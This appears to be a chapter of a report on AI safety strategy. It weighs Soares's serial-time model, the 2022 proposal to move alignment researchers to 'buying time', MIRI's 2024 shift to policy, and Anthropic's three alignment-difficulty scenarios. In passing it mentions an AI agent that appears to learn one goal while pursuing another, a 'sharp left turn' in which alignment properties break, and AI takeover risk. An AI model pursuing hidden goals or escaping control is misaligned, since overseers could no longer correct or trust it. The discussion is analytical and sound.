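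### Soares's thousand person-years

Soares was more specific about what is in short supply. His *A note about differential technological development* (2022) discusses the idea that humanity should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Soares objected to how some AI researchers used the idea. They would say that their work was good on balance because, although it advanced capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, it advanced alignment more.

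Soares's reply uses a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in 5-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he says, it might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that can run in parallel, but each takes 25 years however many people work on it. Soares calls the scarce resource serial time, the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps needs.

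If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Suppose a research project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. The four long pieces then have only 24 years, one less than they need, so AGI arrives before anyone knows how to align it, even though the project did 90 percent of the work measured in person-years.

Soares thinks such long pieces exist wherever researchers still lack the right concepts, such as those for understanding what minds and optimisation are. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for some years to rebuild the ideas. In his reading of history, technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. The next generation learns enough from them to grasp the problem, and is young enough to find a new angle. If alignment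 needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many talented people join at the end. Even 25 years feels fast to him. Watching how present systems behave is closer to parallel work, because many people can make observations at once.

Soares has also argued that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large won't finish in a quarter of the time. He says newcomers with real vision tend to pursue new directions. For example, he sees no synergy between the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher.

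The model's numbers are illustrative, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. His historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where long chains of thought are most common. These examples make it plausible that alignment requires some serial work, but they can't show whether the longest chain takes 5 years or 50.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Soares concluded that serial labour is the bottleneck, and people often say the same of alignment research as a whole. "Bottleneck" can mean three things, and each leads to different advice about where to put additional effort.

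Calling alignment research the bottleneck may mean only that alignment is necessary for a good outcome. An airline needs both pilots and fuel, so it can't decide whether to hire another pilot just from knowing that pilots are necessary. Soares makes a similar point in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) about his own favourite problem, which is that he expects an AI's abilities to generalise to new situations further than its alignment does. He regards solving this problem as necessary but not sufficient, and endorses work on other real problems too.

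A bottleneck may also be the weakest of several inputs that have to go together in fixed proportions. If A is the alignment work done so far and *a* the amount the world needs, and G and *g* are the same quantities for governance in the narrow sense, then

progress = the smaller of A ÷ *a* and G ÷ *g*

If alignment has 20 percent of what it needs and governance has 50 percent, overall progress is 20 percent. More governance work adds nothing for now, while more alignment work adds to progress one for one until alignment also reaches 50 percent and the two fields are equally scarce. This sense of "bottleneck" best supports putting alignment first, but it assumes much more than that the two fields complement each other. Even when two fields are strong complements, adding to the one that is ahead usually has some value.

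However, the formula measures work done, not dollars spent. If 10 million dollars buys one percentage point of the alignment work needed, progress rises by a point. If nobody knows how to make progress on alignment, the same money buys nothing, even though alignment is still the weakest input. Yudkowsky's comment describes something close to this second situation. Lead times can also justify work on the input that is ahead. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, talks have to begin ten years before the world needs it, even if alignment is further behind at that point.

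In Soares's model, the bottleneck is the longest chain of steps. If L is the length of that chain in years, W the total work in person-years, and N the number of people doing it effectively, then

time needed = the larger of L and W ÷ N

Soares sets L at 25 years and W at 1,000 researcher-years. Twenty effective researchers would need 50 years. Forty would need 25, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 400 would still need 25. Hiring is therefore very valuable up to 40 people and, in this model, adds nothing after that. Under Soares's more realistic assumptions, only a twentieth of the labour counts, so the 36 effective researchers would correspond to 720 actual people.

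The time needed also has to fit within the time available. When the chain makes the project late, the only remedies are to shorten it, start it earlier, or move the deadline.

### How the argument comes to support governance

Delaying dangerous AI is a job for governance. Soares's argument can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that alignment has plenty of researchers, that dangerous AI is 15 years away, and that the longest chain of research steps that must be done in order is equally likely to take anything from 5 to 45 years. Alignment researchers then have a 25 percent chance of finishing in time. A hundred more researchers would not improve that chance, but each year of delay would add 2.5 percentage points, so a law that held back dangerous systems for two years would add 5. On this reasoning, the claim that alignment limits everything else becomes a reason to fund lobbying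 for delay. Before the end of 2022, other writers were proposing that alignment researchers work on delay themselves.

The steady return of 2.5 points a year depends on uncertainty about how long the chain takes. If it were certain to take 25 years and the deadline were 10 years away, a five-year pause would achieve nothing, and the pause would have to last at least 15 years. Alignment researchers must also be able to keep working during the pause. A ban that closed their laboratories or took away the systems they study would delay the deadline but also stall the chain.

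Yudkowsky himself moved partway in this direction. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for shutting down the development of advanced AI. He still held that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it. But a year earlier he had dismissed the idea of winning over major governments, and now he took a "tiny flash of hope" from hearing outsiders respond to the risk of extinction by suggesting that perhaps nobody should build AGI.

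Soares drew a narrower conclusion in 2022, that researchers should stop advancing capabilities in the name of alignment, and they could stop without any new law. He warned readers not to take his note as a case against alignment research, which he called "humanity's biggest hope". He thought that a large majority of the futures that go well do so mainly because of major progress on alignment. He also wanted far more effort in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agents are, as long as researchers were careful about publishing advances that might speed up AGI. But he was too pessimistic about that work to want everyone doing it.

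His model contains a good argument for some hiring. If nobody is working on one of the four long pieces, delaying the deadline by a year doesn't help with it, because the start of the work slips by a year too. The first able person to take up that piece may help more than any law. Also, nobody knows in advance which approach contains the right concepts. If each new theoretical programme has an independent 5 percent chance of being on the right track, ten programmes give a 40 percent chance that at least one is. Researchers who can't speed each other up can still try different approaches. So the claim that hiring does little holds best for adding people to work that others are already doing in parallel.

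The case for delay also depends on how companies build AGI. One reader of the note asked whether capabilities research might have long serial chains too. If it does, extra parallel work on capabilities hardly shortens the time available, and Soares's complaint is weaker. The reader guessed that Soares expects AGI to need few further serial steps, if any. Another reader thought that, in practice, almost nothing except scaling (training larger models with more computing power) brings the deadline closer. If AI progress does depend mainly on chips and staff, governments can slow it by restricting chips without slowing theorists, who need only time to think. If it depends on rare insights, such restrictions delay it less.

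### Does alignment need long chains?

Several readers of Soares's note doubted that the chain of serial work is as long as he suggests. One observed that all his examples come from mathematics or theory, which is "almost uniquely serial among human activities". Engineers can do much more in parallel, as the faster technical progress of wartime suggests. Another reader replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can say what solving it would involve even in principle. Once someone invents the framework, an enormous number of engineers could help build on it. This would explain why the serial work comes first, but it leaves open whether the framework is two years away or thirty.

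A different reader suggested that a "craft" of alignment, without rigorous theory, might be good enough for systems up to about human level. Researchers could then use those systems to help align slightly more capable ones, and so on, as long as the craft stayed ahead of capabilities. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". It requires capability to rise gradually, and the reader expected AI to take at least a few years to get from the level of a village idiot to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, and longer to go far beyond him. It also requires AI systems that can do useful alignment research. If they think much faster than people, 25 years of dependent steps may take less than 25 calendar years.

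Soares's reason for doubting the craft is that he expects a "sharp left turn" when a system becomes generally capable. Its abilities would improve suddenly, and many of its earlier alignment properties might break. A craft learned on weaker systems would then fail on the first one that mattered. His disagreement with the reader who proposed escape velocity is therefore less about research management than about whether capability rises smoothly. If it does, researchers can test their methods on each generation of AI before mistakes become irreversible, and the longest chain may consist of many short ones that produce useful results along the way.

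People can expect long chains without demanding a perfect theory. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that came up in the discussion of the note, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. The reader who denied that alignment is an engineering problem had a similar aim, to get through the period of acute risk and leave nearly all the work on a better world until afterwards. Both think that known methods fall short of even this low standard.

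### Can work on real systems shorten the chain?

Companies that build advanced AI in order to study it often argue that theorists can't get far without advanced systems to examine. A reader of the note gave a small example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can't make sense of the filters, the patterns a network learns to detect, in shallow networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they mostly can in deep networks trained on a large collection of photographs. Some steps in the chain may therefore be impossible until a sufficiently capable system exists.

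This can reverse Soares's result. Suppose the chain has 25 steps, researchers complete one a year, and dangerous AI is 24 years away. They fail by one step. Now suppose that capabilities research brings the deadline forward to year 23, but also gives them, from year 20, a system informative enough for them to complete two steps a year. They finish 20 steps in the first 20 years and 6 in the last three, and succeed with one to spare. The capabilities research helps because the faster pace adds three steps, while the earlier deadline loses only one. In 2022 no one had measured the speedup or the lost time for any real project, so researchers could assume whatever values favored their own work.

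Soares expected the last stretch to be too short for this to work. Several groups might make the same discovery at about the same time, companies protect their secrets badly, and excited people talk themselves into going ahead. He thought humanity would have a few years, if it was lucky, after the first weak AGI. One reader wanted to lengthen that period, and estimated that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Building systems close to the limit of what is possible could help, because it leaves less room for a sudden jump. A second reader answered that this interval is probably negative, since people are likely to build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. The disagreement matters for governance because a donor who wants to fund a delay has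 to decide whether an extra year now is worth more or less than an extra year once nearly dangerous systems are in the laboratory.

### A finished technique still needs users

Soares's model ends when the 1,000 person-years are complete, but someone then has to use the result. Suppose five companies are able to build dangerous AI, each has a 90 percent chance of adopting a reliable alignment technique, and a single company failing to adopt it is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is only 59 percent. If a legal requirement, for example, raised each company's chance to 95 percent, the chance that all five adopt it would be 77 percent. As in Dafoe's scheme, the outcome depends heavily on how much the technique adds to the cost of a system.

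In the dispute over interfaces, a defender of the Prague group took Yudkowsky to be hoping that the leading team would build an aligned AGI, gain a decisive advantage, and stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Only one developer has to use the alignment technique in that scenario, so ignoring governments makes some sense. The defender expected a more gradual development in which the most powerful AI would remain much weaker than the rest of the world combined. Many developers would then be running powerful systems, and the technique would protect people only to the extent that companies and governments made sure all of those developers used it.

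## The 2022 proposal to move alignment researchers to buying time

Soares had asked researchers to stop using up the time that alignment needs. In November 2022, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez went further and asked many of them to create more time. Their LessWrong post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, makes an explicit priority claim. They estimated that about 80 percent of alignment researchers worked directly on alignment and thought that 50 percent should, with the rest moving to work that delays dangerous AI. For competent community-builders, who recruit newcomers to the field, they wanted the share doing their usual work to fall from 90 percent to 70 for the same reason.

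Until a few months before the proposal, they had nearly always told technically skilled people to work on the core of the alignment problem. They still thought the problem was very hard, and they expected AGI within about 5 to 15 years.

Most of the examples of "buying time" involve AI companies and researchers rather than lobbying. They include conferences where safety researchers meet company staff, agreements to publish less about capabilities, and tests that detect dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model. They also include papers that test theorists' warnings in experiments, such as one in which an AI agent seems to learn one goal but has learned another. The hope was that companies would slow down if their leaders took the danger seriously and had concrete steps to take. A follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, adds attempts to break the alignment methods that companies plan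 to rely on.

Moving to this work therefore did not always mean leaving alignment for governance. One reader thought tests for dangerous behaviour should mostly count as technical alignment work. Another, using the post's generous definition, guessed that close to 50 percent of the alignment community was already buying time, while Larsen and colleagues had estimated 20 percent. By that reader's estimate, the field had already reached the split the post proposed.

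### The multiplier argument

The main reason for the proposal is that a delay helps everyone who works on alignment. Emrik, a reader, spelled out the arithmetic under the copy that Akash Wasil (2022) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose that AGI is T years away and that each alignment researcher produces one unit of research a year. A person who stays in alignment contributes T units before the deadline. If the same person instead delays AGI by d years, and n other people are doing alignment research, those people produce n × d extra units. Delay is the better choice when

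n × d > T

If there are 300 alignment researchers and AGI is ten years away, someone who spent those ten years buying time would need to delay AGI by about 12 days (10/300 of a year) to do as much good as an average alignment researcher. Emrik at first called this point probably the most important thing they had read on the forum, but later became much less optimistic about it.

Larsen and colleagues' own rough estimate was that an hour of an alignment researcher's time spent on delay would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research. In the simple model, this corresponds to a delay of roughly 18 to 60 days per career. They were still revising the calculation and had not published it, so readers could not check where the range came from.

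The 12-day figure assumes that researchers are equally productive, that the extra time is as useful as the time before it, and that one person can cause a delay. It also applies only to the first person who switches, while the proposal would move many. If 240 of the 300 researchers work on alignment and 90 of them leave, the remaining 150 produce less in each year of delay. At one unit of research per person per year, the 90 would have produced 900 units in ten years, so they have to delay AGI by six years to make up for that loss, or about 24 days each.

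A six-year delay is a lot to expect from 90 people. The proposal looks better if some researchers are much more valuable than others, and Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They wanted people with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in research and others to buy time for them. If each of the 90 who leave would have produced a tenth as much as each of the 150 who stay, the loss is only 90 units, and a delay of about seven months makes up for it.

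This version requires people to know which group they belong to. Larsen and colleagues thought that 6 to 12 months of trying often reveals who has a chance of being among the best, but that it seems extremely hard to tell within the top tenth of junior researchers. Emrik argued that delaying AI depends on social influence, which a few people have in enormous amounts, so ability to buy time may vary even more than research ability, and mediocre alignment researchers may be just as mediocre at diplomacy.

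### Where the value of a delay comes from

In the model, total research is the number of people doing it multiplied by the years they have. If M of N researchers leave to buy time, and each of them buys k years, the total is

(N − M) × (T + kM)

and it is largest when M = N ÷ 2 − T ÷ 2k. However good people are at causing delay, the best share of them to put on it never exceeds one half, because a delay has no value here without researchers to use it. With 300 researchers, ten years, and two months of delay per person, the best number is 120, or 40 percent. That is the lower end of the 40 to 60 percent that Larsen and colleagues recommended, and it would take a total delay of 20 years to justify it. With equally able researchers, then, the model supports some movement towards buying time but not their target.

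The formula also implies that the argument fails if alignment research achieves nothing, because 300 people would then achieve nothing in an extra year, or if researchers have already solved alignment, because they would have no use for the year. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, lists a related objection, that delay may gain little if safety work done far in advance is nearly useless. A person who thinks current alignment research is hopeless therefore can't use the multiplier to justify delay. They could still argue for delay on other grounds, such as that people would live longer before a catastrophe or that better researchers might appear.

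The break-even delay is 12 days no matter how broadly one defines governance. The case for buying time depends on the value of alignment, and it gets stronger as alignment research improves, as long as the research isn't finished.

### Three hundred against thirty thousand

Linch, another forum user, doubted that buying time could compete with alignment research. Linch had last heard an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 30,000 people trying to advance AI capabilities. Linch reasoned that, naively, buying time would then be 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so only someone with a huge comparative advantage should attempt it. Emrik replied that the number of people working on capabilities cancels out, because it lowers the chance of success for both activities.

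Linch did not derive the factor of 100, but one simple model yields it. Suppose that progress in capabilities is proportional to the number of people working on it, and that a time-buyer persuades one of those 30,000 people to quit for good. Progress slows by one part in 30,000, which delays a deadline ten years away by about three hours. Three extra hours for each of 300 alignment researchers add up to a tenth of a researcher-year, and the time-buyer has given up 100 times that, or ten researcher-years.

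Emrik is right that the break-even point stays at 12 days whether 3,000 or 300,000 people work on capabilities. But the number of people working on capabilities affects how hard it is to cause a 12-day delay. In the same model, 100 average capabilities researchers would have to quit for the whole ten years. If only 3,000 people worked on capabilities, ten would have to quit.

Linch's objection is strong when time-buyers win people over one at a time. It is much weaker when a single decision slows everybody, as a law or a company's choice to halt a training run might, because the work of obtaining the decision need not grow in proportion to the number of people it binds. Linch expected that work to grow somewhat, because companies would install alignment if it came as a free software package, whereas a request to hold off building AGI threatens the plans of everyone who wants to build it.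 Emrik accepted this, but added that a larger field gives a good argument more people to reach. Since each convert matters less in a larger field, that helps only if the argument spreads with little effort, for example through a paper that everybody reads.

Max Clarke, a third participant, thought there were probably more like 30 people at the frontier of alignment and 3,000 at the frontier of capabilities. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but the other 270 alignment researchers would then give up very little by leaving research. If they could influence the 3,000, which Clarke called a big "if", the odds would not be so bad. The case for buying time is strongest in this heavy-tailed version of the proposal.

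Recruiting more researchers is a more obvious way to get more research done. One reader who liked many of the suggested projects observed that doubling a small alignment community is relatively easy, while delaying AGI means stopping many people from doing what they have incentives to do. In the simple model, going from 300 researchers to 600 is worth as much as moving AGI from ten years away to twenty. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field grew from about 300 full-time workers in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, whereas no one has delayed AGI by ten years. This growth also halves the break-even delay, to about six days, so successful recruitment strengthens the case for buying time afterwards. But extra people can replace extra years only if their work can proceed in parallel, which Soares denied for the most important steps.

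### Wentworth's question about who decides

In a discussion that Wasil moderated, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pressed Larsen on how anyone would cause a delay. Wentworth thought most of the value lay in working out which particular people should make which decisions, and then talking to them. He said a start-up that sells software to hospitals should find out who at each hospital decides on purchases, rather than buy advertisements in medical magazines. The post had made him picture people running around spreading the message of AI risk to nobody in particular.

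Larsen agreed that reaching the key decision-makers directly has far more effect per unit of effort, but he still thought it worthwhile to persuade ordinary employees. He gave a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and DeepMind are racing. An OpenAI employee testing a model during training sees its intelligence rapidly passing human level, stops the run and shows the graph to the company's leaders. They warn DeepMind, and the two companies pause and use their roughly human-level systems to solve alignment before anyone else catches up. Larsen guessed that they would have about six months.

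Six extra months for 300 researchers are worth 150 researcher-years, as much as 15 people produce in ten years. A person with a 1 in 15 chance of bringing about such a pause, for instance by convincing that employee, would therefore add as much research in expectation as by doing ten years of it themselves. If hundreds of people each try to persuade whoever will listen, few will have anything like that chance.

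Wentworth doubted that persuading employees would make a company act sensibly. He said that organisations of more than about 100 people are almost never sane, because staff work towards whatever the organisation can easily see and reward. If passing a safety test lets a team release its product, the team will learn to pass the test, even if its members worry about AI risk. He thought a promise not to publish capabilities advances was more realistic, because outsiders can easily tell when a company breaks it. Larsen answered that incentives might line up well enough if everybody at the company knew that training too large a model would kill them all, but he said he held this view only weakly.

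Wentworth also warned against justifying work by multiplying a tiny improvement by something enormous, when other work would achieve far more. It is easy to make this mistake with the 12-day figure. A 12-day delay sounds easy to achieve, but in the simple model it means slowing the whole world's AI progress by one part in 300 for a decade.

### Early time and end time

The model treats every year alike, but Larsen and colleagues thought that a year just before AGI would be worth much more than a year now. There would be more researchers, they would understand the problem better, and they could study systems close to the dangerous ones. They might also have AI assistants, which could plausibly make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable. The extra time would also be serial, so it would help with work that has to be done in sequence. At a factor of 5, the break-even delay falls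 from 12 days to less than two and a half.

Mau, a LessWrong user, pointed out that slowing down earlier can use up the more valuable time near the end. Suppose a cautious company leads its rivals by six months and slows down for four months now, leaving it a two-month lead when dangerous systems are close. If each month at the end is worth five ordinary ones, the company has used up four months that could have been worth twenty. Mau preferred standards and regulations that would restrain the race near the end, and thought the name "buying time" hid the difference between time now and time near the end. Larsen and colleagues had distinguished the two in their post, but their headline percentages cover both.

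Slowing the cautious companies might also let a reckless one build AGI first. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others had a lead of more than six months over less careful competitors. They thought most of the risk came from having no solution to the alignment problem, so they accepted a somewhat lower chance that anyone would use a solution in exchange for a better chance of finding one. Larsen considered this trade-off the strongest argument against buying time.

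Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on how difficult one thinks alignment is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a delay raises the chance of finding a solution by 5 percentage points but lowers the chance that the winning company would use it from 80 percent to 70. If the chance of finding a solution without the delay is 20 percent, the delay raises the chance that a solution is both found and used from 16 percent to 17.5. If it is 60 percent, the delay lowers that chance from 48 percent to 45.5.

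Extra years also change who holds power when AGI arrives. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the research organisation Forethought lists advantages of a later arrival, such as more resources and better understanding before the critical period, but it also thinks authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future. A donor who cares about that, as well as about avoiding an AI takeover, has to count it against the value of each extra year.

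### Doing it badly, or dishonestly

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the main danger was what advocacy would do to the people who took it up. He said political projects offer tempting opportunities to exaggerate, lie or otherwise behave immorally to gain power. He expected this to drive away people of high integrity and to muddle the concept of alignment, both for the public and within the field. One reader asked why the community couldn't sacrifice a little honesty while the world was at stake and recover it later. Habryka answered that people who have become slightly less honest and clear-headed care slightly less about recovering, so they keep giving up more of both. He added that somebody still has to solve alignment eventually, which takes the kind of thinking they would have lost.

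Habryka's objection identifies a loss that the model leaves out. If advocacy makes the remaining 300 researchers 1 percent less productive for ten years, the loss is 30 researcher-years, which would cancel the benefit of more than a month of delay. Nobody has measured such an effect, and Habryka's evidence is his reading of how institutions decay, so 1 percent could be much too high or much too low. *Ways to buy time* agreed with many of his concerns and asked readers to understand them deeply before starting such work.

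Attempts to buy time can also do more harm than good. Clarke argued that a clumsy attempt may fail to slow anyone and also make machine-learning researchers unwilling to cooperate later, whereas a failed alignment project usually does no harm. Another participant, RobertM, replied that research carries a similar risk, because work begun in the name of alignment has often advanced capabilities. Wentworth gave the example of Elon Musk, who became worried about AI early on and then helped found OpenAI. According to Wentworth, it is not an unusual view that this did more harm than all other efforts to warn people about AI did good.

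A reader of *Ways to buy time* who worked at an AI company had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and judged that 2 of them gave an argument without clear flaws. The reader therefore expected a large outreach campaign to mostly spread false beliefs that happened to make people cautious, and guessed that this would do more harm than good. The sample is small and the reader was the only judge, but the result bears directly on a proposal to move a large share of the field, since a few skilled people might succeed at outreach that hundreds would do badly. The reader advised anyone who wanted to influence the companies to join their safety and governance teams.

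Jan Kulveit, who had introduced the Prague research group that Yudkowsky criticised, thought that the post had reinvented AI governance under another name without learning what people in governance already knew. He suspected that anyone the post persuaded to switch would be poorly suited to the most ambitious projects, because a promising strategist would have discovered the importance of governance long before late 2022. He feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one. Larsen and colleagues had admitted to having little experience of the governance community. Their inexperience weakens their estimate of how much delay an alignment researcher could cause, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about the value of delay.

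### Coordination as a way to get methods adopted

TW123, a LessWrong user, agreed that more time would be good but objected to measuring everything else by it. TW123 expected a continuing effort to make systems more reliable, with no moment at which the problem is solved, and thought that coordination between companies could determine whether they adopt alignment methods at all. Larsen and colleagues had listed readiness to use expensive methods as an additional benefit, but TW123 considered it a main one, along with persuading companies and governments to spend their own much larger resources on safety.

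One estimate in the post supports TW123. Larsen and colleagues estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, each measure on a published list for aligning advanced AI at short notice would have only about a 20 percent chance of being used. Outreach that raised this chance to 40 percent would double each measure's expected benefit without delaying AGI. The multiplier omits this benefit, so it understates the value of some governance work, though it may also overstate how much time that work can buy.

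Mau thought that governments could contribute to both goals, and that alignment researchers overlooked this because they knew politics mainly from the news. Some agreements between companies to slow down might violate antitrust law, so Mau suggested changing the law or how officials enforce it. A standards body could also give competitors a more acceptable setting to agree on, for example, when to stop a training run. If one leading company refused to cooperate and the others had too small a lead to wait for it, Mau thought that only government action might be enough.

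## MIRI's 2024 turn to policy and Anthropic's three scenarios for alignment difficulty

Larsen and colleagues had asked individual researchers to leave alignment for work on delay. MIRI made a similar move as an organisation. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. Few groups had worked on alignment for longer or thought the problem harder. In March 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had also tied its plans to the difficulty of alignment. It described what it would do under three scenarios instead of settling on one estimate.

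### How MIRI came to put policy first

MIRI has changed course several times. Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) invited people to join that programme if they wanted to use software and experiments to work on the field's old conceptual confusions. MIRI (2018) described its budget as "dominated by researcher salaries".

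In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then. For the next two years it looked for better plans, supported smaller research projects and wrote up its views, including in *AGI Ruin*. It still did not turn to governments. Bourgon explained in MIRI's 2024 strategy update that the obstacles to a worldwide agreement on AI had seemed so obvious that the organisation had "much more hope" in a technical solution, despite little technical progress.

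Bourgon named two things that changed this. One was declining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and suggested that very dangerous AI might need few further insights. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how far away AGI was. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person answered 52.

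The other change was that policy seemed able to achieve more. Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon says MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023.

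He wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. This is the right kind of argument for a priority, because it compares what different kinds of work would achieve, and it does not rely on the breadth of governance. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. That May, MIRI's communications strategy set out its new priorities, with policy, communications and technical governance research all above technical alignment research.

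The turn to policy moved money within a fairly steady budget. From 2019 to 2023, MIRI spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year, and it projected $5.6 million for 2024. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and, as a median projection, $8 million in 2026, with roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. But MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so the research figure is a poor measure of its alignment spending. It still supports what it calls a small amount of in-house alignment research, but gives no separate figure for it.

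In 2024 MIRI did not know whether donors who had funded alignment research would fund advocacy. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised 3.4 million dollars against a target of 6 million, matching funds included. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors contributed, and the 155 who had given before supplied 62 percent of the direct donations. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added 2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, added 10 million. In total, the new money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

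### The same difficulty, a different ranking

MIRI thought alignment was extremely hard in both 2021 and 2024, but it ranked policy differently in the two years. An example with invented numbers shows how these positions can be consistent. Suppose alignment is very hard in every case, and spending another $10 million on alignment research would reduce risk by 0.04 points if AGI is 30 years away and by 0.01 points if it is nine years away. Spending the same amount on policy would reduce risk by 0.005 points while officials ignore the subject and by 0.02 points once they take an interest.

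| | Officials ignore the subject | Officials take an interest |
|---|---|---|
| AGI 30 years away | alignment 0.04, policy 0.005 | alignment 0.04, policy 0.02 |
| AGI nine years away | alignment 0.01, policy 0.005 | alignment 0.01, policy 0.02 |

Policy comes out ahead of alignment only in the bottom right cell, where forecasts are shorter and the Senate is friendlier. Alignment is equally hard in all four cells, so a donor who knows only that it is very hard can't tell which cell applies.

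MIRI's view of how hard alignment is probably changed too, so its history does not isolate a single cause for its turn to policy. The failure of the 2017 programme was some evidence that the problem was harder than MIRI's researchers had hoped, or that their approach was poor. But that failure came more than two years before the turn to policy, and MIRI kept looking for technical plans in the meantime.

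The turn also changed the purpose of a delay. Larsen and colleagues wanted to give researchers already working on alignment more years, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those researchers can succeed. MIRI reports that both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather find ways to enhance human intelligence, for instance by running a scanned human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to the enhanced humans.

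This preserves the case for delay if alignment is extremely difficult, but the delay would have to be much longer. In the comments on MIRI's update, one reader expected enhancement through repeated embryo selection to take decades or generations. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is right, the child would need twenty years or more to become a researcher. A five-year halt would then achieve little on Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, though it could be very valuable to someone who thinks ordinary researchers are five years short of a solution.

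MIRI researcher Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that a policy push could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the longer run. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and the measurements behind them. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

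Her point about comparative advantage limits what others can infer from the decision. A reader commenting on MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that the ranking might be right for MIRI but asked whether it held for work on AI risk as a whole. An organisation with a failed research programme and two well-known spokesmen has a stronger reason to move into advocacy than a laboratory whose experiments are going well.

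### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. It divided this range into three scenarios but did not assign them probabilities.

In the optimistic scenarios, known techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and its own Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles. The main dangers would be deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic said that it might then move some effort to helping policymakers with these structural risks, and that its alignment work would mostly bring forward the benefits of AI.

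In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic saw its main contribution here as finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading them to other developers. Researchers could keep improving methods like Constitutional AI if alignment were medium-easy, while interpretability research seemed the most promising approach if it were medium-hard.

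In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm". Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might put its collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

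Alignment research is useful in all three scenarios, but its purpose changes. Anthropic separates "alignment capabilities", new methods for making models behave well, from "alignment science", which tests whether the methods work. It expected alignment capabilities to matter most if safety turned out to be tractable, and alignment science to become increasingly important if it did not. In a pessimistic world, the repeated failure of good methods would be the main sign that the problem is insoluble, and careful tests would be the way to convince others of this. A donor who wants governments to stop AI development might therefore fund alignment science to give them a reason to do so.

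Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and advised people to assume they could be in the pessimistic one unless they have sufficient evidence against it. This advice is sensible but hard to base a budget on. It also leaves much of the work of showing that nobody should build AI systems to a company that sells them. Anthropic acknowledged that its work on AI development might bias it, but it was referring to its forecasts of rapid progress.

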